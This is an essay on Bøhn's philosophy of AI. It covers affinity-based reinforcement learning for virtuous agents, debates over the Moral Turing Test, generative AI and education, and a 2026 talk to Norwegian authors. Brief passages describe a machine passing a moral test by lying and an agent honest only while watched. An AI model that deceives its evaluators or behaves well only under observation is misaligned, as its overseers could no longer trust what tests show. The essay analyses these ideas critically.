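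Vishwanath and colleagues prefer the systemic kind for training. An agent can learn the answers to a fixed list of scripted choices, but in a large branching game it cannot explore every possibility and has fewer ways to cheat. The dilemmas are also closer to everyday ones, such as choosing between one's own interests and a group's, than to trolley problems. They sketch a simplified version with three places (office, restaurant and home) and eight actions, such as admitting a traveller, feeding the family and refusing a bribe. Honesty depends on how the agent responds to bribes, and compassion depends on whether it provides food and heat.

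### Affinity-based reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually settles on a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. If money were the only reward in *Papers, Please*, the agent would learn to take bribes whenever they paid. Vishwanath and colleagues leave the reward as it is and add a second term to what the agent maximises. In slightly simplified notation:

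J = E(R) − λL

L = (1/M) × Σ (p(a) − p₀(a))²

E(R) is the reward the agent can expect. M is the number of available actions, p(a) is how often the agent currently chooses action a, and p₀(a), called the prior, is how often the designers want it to choose a. L is the average squared gap between p(a) and p₀(a), and λ sets how much that gap matters.

Suppose an agent can only take or refuse a bribe, and the prior is to refuse 95 per cent of the time. If the agent refuses 60 per cent of the time, it is off by 0.35 on both actions, so L is 0.35², or 0.1225. Refusing 90 per cent of the time would lower L to 0.0025. With λ set at 10, this change is worth 1.2 points to the agent, so it gains by becoming more honest as long as it loses less than 1.2 points of reward by doing so. If λ is zero, the agent maximises only reward, and if λ is very large, it nearly copies the prior.

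The method came from two of the co-authors, Charl Maree and Christian Omlin, who had used it to train investment agents with different personalities. Maree's (2023) doctoral thesis at Agder contrasts it with constrained reinforcement learning, which forbids an agent from entering certain states, whereas an affinity only makes some behaviour more attractive. The paper's example is a delivery van in Manhattan that prefers right turns because they are safer and still reaches its destination, though not by the shortest route.

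This version of the formula uses only overall frequencies, so an officer could match the prior exactly by refusing 95 per cent of bribes and still accept those from the most dangerous travellers. The authors therefore suggest a local version in which the prior depends on the situation. The prior for bravery might be 50 per cent when a relative is sick and higher when one is dying. They would measure the gap between behaviour and prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

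The local version is closer to Aristotle, who thought that the right amount of bravery depends on the circumstances. But it also gives the designers more to decide, since they must specify what a virtuous officer would do in each kind of case. A prior doesn't remove Bøhn's worry that nobody quite knows what morality is, but it at least lets others inspect the designers' moral assumptions. The authors consider this an advantage of the method, because virtue requires acting for the right reasons and people need some way to check an agent's reasons.

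They also say that the agent becomes virtuous instead of utilitarian because it no longer depends on reward alone. This is doubtful, since the agent still maximises a single number, the reward minus a penalty for departing from the prior. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) ask whether any such method can avoid turning ethical guidance back into a single reward, and suggest that this problem may be a limitation of standard reinforcement learning itself.

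### From the design to trained agents

The 2022 paper presents a design but reports no trained agent. Jakob Stenseke, who was working on the same idea independently of the Agder group, presents what he calls the first technical implementation of artificial virtuous agents in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022). His agents either consumed or shared limited resources, and those that mixed selfish and selfless behaviour had the lowest death rate.

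Vishwanath and Omlin tried out the Agder design without Bøhn in *Exploring Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Designing Artificial Virtuous Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2024). They trained an agent in a small game based on *Papers, Please*, using affinities to steer it towards refusing bribes and feeding its family. Ghasemi and Crowley report that the agent chose the honest action more often as λ rose, and came close to the prior when λ was large. One would expect this from the formula, so the result shows that the method can steer behaviour but not that the agent has learned what honesty is. Ghasemi and Crowley call the work a major step but point out that it involved a single agent and a risk of arrest set by the experimenters, and that the results were sensitive to the choice of λ and prior.

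Ghasemi and Crowley propose a more demanding test of virtue, which is whether a disposition survives when the agent's incentives or partners change. For example, an honest agent should stay honest when bribes get larger. Their own plan for virtuous agents includes affinities, along with learning from other agents and keeping several objectives separate.

Vishwanath and Omlin (2026) have since tested the local version in a more complicated game. In *Fog of Love*, they concede that their earlier agent resolved only one dilemma and had few actions to choose from. They built a new environment from a board game about a couple. Each player has private goals for traits such as discipline, sensitivity and gentleness, and both must also keep the relationship satisfying. In each scene, each agent chooses one of three options. The choices change their trait scores, and matching choices usually increase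 their satisfaction with the relationship. Agents trained with a standard method did not do well at either their private goals or the shared one, while agents with local affinities did better at both.

This is an advance in difficulty, but the idea of virtue has become less substantive. The traits include extraversion, and a player may draw cards that require a strongly negative score for it. An agent can therefore succeed by becoming as introverted as its cards require, whether or not a good person would be that introverted.

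## Moral machines, education and creative work, 2024 to 2026

The 2022 paper on artificial virtuous agents proposed a way to train machines to behave well. Two years later, in *The Moral Turing Test: a defense*, Bøhn asked whether an artificial intelligence can act morally at all, a more basic question. He explains what he thinks is at stake, defends a behavioural test, the Moral Turing Test, as a good sufficiency test for acting morally, and ends with some general objections he anticipates.

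Bøhn claims that passing the Moral Turing Test is enough to show that a machine acts morally, but he does not claim that a machine must pass in order to act morally. A sufficiency test of this kind proves nothing about a candidate that fails. Winning a chess tournament, for example, shows that a player knows how to play chess, but the losers know how to play too.

The strength of this claim depends on what acting morally involves. In *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, a Russian survey of such tests, Antipov (2025) draws on Bøhn's paper for one reading, that acting morally means having enough autonomy to choose an action that counts as moral. If this is autonomy in the loose sense of Bøhn's book on technology, a machine could have it without being conscious.

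### How the test works

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test in 2000. It restricts Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner, to conversations about morality. If human judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance, the machine counts as a moral agent. The test is attractive because it doesn't require people to agree on a moral theory first.

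Allen and his colleagues noticed that this version mostly tests reasoning. That may satisfy followers of Kant, who care about the principles behind an action, but a machine could talk well about kindness and never do anything kind. Thomas and Hussain (2023) make this their main objection in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* because they think morality is mainly about what agents do.

Allen and his colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, without any details that would reveal which is which. The judge says whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes unless judges pick it as the less moral one significantly more often than they pick the human.

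The comparative version also avoids a problem with the conversational one, in which a judge can ask whether she is talking to a machine. An honest machine will say yes and fail. This does not undermine a sufficiency test, which allows moral machines to fail. The more serious problem is that a machine can improve its chance of passing by lying.

Experiments with language models show other ways to fail a moral Turing test. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The participants then had to say where each evaluation came from. They were able to identify the computer, and the researchers suggest this may be because its answers seemed better than the human ones.

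Antipov also describes a study by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, who collected judgements on 60 moral scenarios from 230 people and from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, then showed them to new participants. These participants preferred the models' justifications in morally complex cases, but tended to disagree with a judgement when they suspected a model had produced it. A machine could therefore fail because its judges are prejudiced. Neither study counts against Bøhn's thesis, which does not concern machines that fail.

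### Proudfoot's reply

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot replied to Bøhn later in 2024 in the same journal, with "Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test". According to Antipov, she raises the problem of false positives, since a machine might pass because its programmer was cunning or the judge was gullible. False positives are the right objection to raise against a sufficiency test, which can fail any number of moral machines and still be sound, but must not pass machines that do not act morally.

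Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that participants did no better than chance at telling three suitably prompted AI systems from humans. They conclude that current systems can imitate people in short interactions, and that this raises questions about how well the Turing test measures intelligence. A test based on a short moral conversation would presumably be open to the same doubt.

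One possible defence is that a test can be good without being infallible. We also judge one another's morals by behaviour, and swindlers sometimes fool us. Longer and more varied tests would catch more swindlers, whether human or artificial. But when we learn that a man was honest only while being watched, we conclude that we were wrong about him, not that he used to be moral and then stopped. So passing a test can be strong evidence that a machine is moral, but it does not make the machine moral.

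*In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (Bøhn, 2025) is a three-page reply to Proudfoot. Antipov cites it for the point that the test detects artificial morality, not natural morality. Antipov defines artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable code, so that a computer can apply moral rules and principles.

The word "artificial" can mean two things. Artificial light is real light from an unusual source, but an artificial flower is not a flower. If artificial morality is like artificial light, a machine that passes the test really acts morally, and Bøhn still has to deal with the cunning programmer. If it is like an artificial flower, false positives matter less, because passing doesn't show that a machine acts morally as people do. But the original question was interesting because it was about morality in that sense.

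### Looking inside the machine

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, had already argued that such a test is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system ethically. They propose verification instead, and say engineers should design a transparent system that explicitly represents the norms behind its decisions, so that others can check them. Antipov also cites their objection that the test ultimately relies on imitation as its criterion of moral behaviour. Since people often behave badly, a machine could resemble us closely without behaving well.

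Suppose two hospital robots have never made an error in handing out medicine. One has an explicit rule against giving a drug to a patient who refuses it, while the other has no such rule but has never met such a patient. A test of past behaviour could not tell them apart, but an engineer who inspected their rules could, so Arnold and Scheutz have the better method for deciding whether to let a robot onto a ward.

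But verification requires somebody to choose the norms and write them down first, which brings back the disagreements that Allen and his colleagues wanted to avoid. It also works best for systems that engineers have built around explicit norms, and a language model that has learned from examples may contain none. Bøhn can accept that verification is the better way to certify a machine and still hold that behaviour can show that it acts morally. Antipov reaches a similar compromise from the other side, arguing that the test is useful for showing that a system is ethically safe but does not prove that it is a moral agent in the human sense.

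### Moral action without consciousness

Bøhn sees no reason to think machines are conscious. This contradicts his defence of the Moral Turing Test only if acting morally requires consciousness, and philosophers disagree about that. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020), a paper on digital persons, sets out the main positions. One is that a machine without mental states cannot be a moral agent, however closely its behaviour resembles ours. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders instead accept a "mind-less morality", in which moral agency depends on how an agent functions, described at a suitably abstract level. Many people already talk about companies this way, saying that a company acted wrongly without supposing that it feels anything.

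*Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that a language model used for moral tasks needs to be reliable, open to correction and worthy of public trust, but that nobody needs to establish first that it has genuine moral understanding.

The harder question for Bøhn is why outward behaviour should be enough to show that a machine acts morally if it is no reason to believe that the machine is conscious. By the reasoning of his Hamlet comparison, playing a brave man does not make an actor brave.

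The best defence of trusting behaviour as a sign of moral action, but not of consciousness, is that some things consist in what one does. An actor who pretends to grieve on stage does not grieve, but if the script tells him to give a beggar some money, and he gives real money to a real beggar, he has given it. Similarly, a program that makes legal moves on a chessboard is playing chess, whatever goes on inside it. Bøhn can hold both positions if acting morally is like giving money or playing chess.

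Kant's example of a shopkeeper shows the limits of this answer. The shopkeeper never overcharges inexperienced customers, but only because honesty is good for business. Kant says that he acts as duty requires, but not from duty. A judge who sees only the fair prices cannot tell him from a shopkeeper who cares about honesty. If moral action requires the right motive, behaviour alone cannot show that an action is moral, and the 2022 paper on virtuous agents itself says that virtue requires acting for the right reasons. A defender could reply that a machine can have reasons without feelings, but would then need to examine how the machine reaches its decisions as well as what it does.

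Responsibility is another obstacle. *When is any agent a moral agent?* ties moral agency to whether we can appropriately hold the agent responsible for its actions and their consequences, and rejects the Moral Turing Test as a litmus test for it. Blaming or punishing a machine would seem to achieve little if the machine could not mind. So Bøhn's two views fit together if acting morally means reliably finding and doing the right thing, but much less well if it also means deserving praise and blame.

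Bøhn told the University of Agder that much of the value in humans and animals lies in consciousness. A machine without consciousness could therefore have duties of a sort towards us while we owed it nothing. Its owner could switch it off without wronging it, even if it had behaved well.

### Generative AI and *dannelse*

Bøhn's essay of January 2024, "Kan generativ kunstig intelligens opplyse og danne oss?" ("Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Enlighten and Cultivate Us?"), is mainly about education. Older AI mostly sorts existing data, for example by deciding whether a photograph shows a certain person. Generative AI makes something new, such as a new picture of that person. Bøhn argues that the more we depend on it to produce text, sound and pictures, the more we work against enlightenment and *dannelse*.

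Bøhn uses Kant's 1784 definition of enlightenment as a person's emergence from self-inflicted immaturity. Children are immature through no fault of their own, but adults often choose to be by letting others think and decide for them. Bøhn admits that he has left the traffic rules and the curtains at home to other people. A person is enlightened when she takes responsibility for her answer and can defend it, whether or not she agrees with authority. If a priest says that God exists, she is no more enlightened for automatically denying it than for automatically believing it.

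*Dannelse*, the Norwegian counterpart of the German *Bildung*, means forming oneself into a good and civilised person. The nearest English word is "cultivation". In Bøhn's own theory, it also involves a good understanding of how the general relates to the particular. In his example, a dinner guest can use a knife and fork, wait her turn to speak and stay at the table until everyone has finished, and still not be properly *dannet*. She must also understand that people eat together partly to get to know one another. Then she can relax the rules when the children have friends over. The dinner becomes unpleasant if the host thinks only of the rules, and barbaric if the host ignores them.

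People learn to think for themselves through practice as well as theory, and Bøhn thinks generative AI takes away the practice. He regards reading, writing and talking as three ways of thinking that strengthen one another. If a pupil has one machine write for her and another read texts aloud to her, only talking is left. Bøhn calls this example a caricature, but he hypothesizes that handing over any of the three weakens our ability to think for ourselves.

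He imagines that students can either write a text and ask the technology for corrections, or ask it for a text and add a personal touch. The first gives more practice in writing, but he expects the second to prevail, especially if schools introduce the tools early. Students are busy and under pressure to get good marks, so they have little reason to write what a machine can write faster and better for free. He grants that people and machines might improve each other, but doubts they will. We may learn a shorter route from Google Maps, but mostly we just follow its directions, and before long it feels awkward to manage without it.

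The evidence is thin, as Bøhn partly admits. He cites the 2022 international PISA tests, in which Norwegian teenagers' reading and arithmetic scores were the lowest since the early 2000s, and guesses that digital tools are part of the reason, though he notes that correlation is not causation. The pupils also took the tests before ChatGPT came out, so the results could be evidence about screens in schools but not about generative AI.

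His argument about practice is stronger than his argument about authority. A student who asks for a draft, checks every claim in it and can defend the result has taken responsibility for what she thinks, which is all that Kant's definition requires. But she has had less practice working out a thought on paper.

The dinner party example also bears on the Moral Turing Test. A guest with correct table manners is not *dannet* unless she understands their purpose, so here Bøhn asks for more than correct behaviour. He could answer that her understanding shows in her behaviour when the situation changes, as when the children's friends arrive. A good moral test would then have to include many situations that the machine's designers had not foreseen.

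### Learning analytics

Bøhn has also co-written a paper on learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about pupils and students to improve teaching. *Implementing Learning Analytics in Norway* (2024), by Wasson, Giannakos and colleagues, with Bøhn as the last of six authors, describes the work of an expert commission that examined the subject for the Ministry of Education and Research. The commission delivered an interim report in June 2022, covering everything from primary schools to universities and vocational training.

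The paper presents four dilemmas, concerning data, learning, governance and competence. These are areas where Norway needs more knowledge and reflection, and has to make political and legal choices. The commission's final report illustrates how such questions overlap. Data protection law allows schools to process personal data only if necessary for the purpose, so a school that wants to record how pupils use a mathematics program has to ask whether the data would help anyone teach or learn. The commission also considered whether learning analytics needs more regulation, but noted that it is difficult to separate from the general digitalisation of education.

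The final report's title is a question about where learning went "in all the bustle". Bøhn ends his essay on generative AI by asking nearly the same thing about the practice of enlightenment and *dannelse*.

### A talk to Norwegian authors

On 31 October 2026 Bøhn spoke about AI and creativity at a members' meeting of the Norwegian authors' union. This account of the talk relies on a blog post by one critical listener, Øyvind (2026), titled *Tanker om maskiner som tenker* ("Thoughts on Machines That Think"). Øyvind found Bøhn entertaining but would rather have heard the physicist and AI researcher Inga Strümke.

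According to Øyvind, Bøhn began with a pile of stones that prehuman creatures gathered 3.2 million years ago, which he considers the first known technology. Art, symbols and imagination came only with our own species. He then moved quickly to the present, when students use AI to write assignments and writers use it to translate and do research. He expected AI to take over some academic disciplines wholly or partly, and mentioned mathematics because it is "only about logical deduction".

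Øyvind objects that mathematicians had to invent imaginary numbers and calculus, and that nobody could have deduced them. AI had solved famous problems by the time of the talk, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. This supports Bøhn's forecast for the discipline but not his reason for it.

Bøhn reassured authors that machines would not replace their creative work. He said AI might produce hospital romances with predictable plots and flat language, but only beings with consciousness and imagination could write innovative texts. This claim is hard to maintain if Øyvind is right that mathematics takes invention, because AI systems solve mathematical problems. Either those systems are conscious, which Bøhn sees no reason to believe, or inventive work does not always require consciousness.

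A case closer to literature comes from philosophy. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should Philosophers Use More AI?"), reports that in July 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written entirely by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The philosopher Simon Goldstein directed the work and submitted the article, and the journal knew how he had produced it. The article shows that a machine-written text can meet a standard that editors normally apply to new work by philosophers. It does not show what a machine would write unprompted, since Goldstein directed the work, or that a machine could write a great novel.

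The claim is also hard to reconcile with Bøhn's earlier views. In the 2024 essay he wrote that generative AI can in principle make almost everything humans make. He may distinguish a new thing from a new kind of thing, since a portrait in a familiar style can be new without being innovative. But he would still have to explain why innovation requires consciousness when moral action apparently does not. A reader can judge whether a novel is original without knowing who wrote it, just as a judge in the comparative test assesses an action without knowing who performed it.

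### Regulation and risk

In Øyvind's account, Bøhn predicted that society would develop social norms and legislation for the use of AI, as it always has after great leaps in technology, but did not propose any particular law. Øyvind thought Bøhn pictured the future as a steady continuation of the present, although technological change is speeding up.

The forecast is also more hopeful than his discussion of the prisoner's dilemma in *Teknologiens filosofi*. Laws can solve such a dilemma by penalizing those who press on, but they work less well when the competitors are countries under no common authority.

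Bøhn's 2024 essay does not discuss superintelligence or catastrophic risk from AI, and Øyvind reports no discussion of either in the talk. The essay mentions artificial general intelligence only in a footnote distinguishing it from generative AI.
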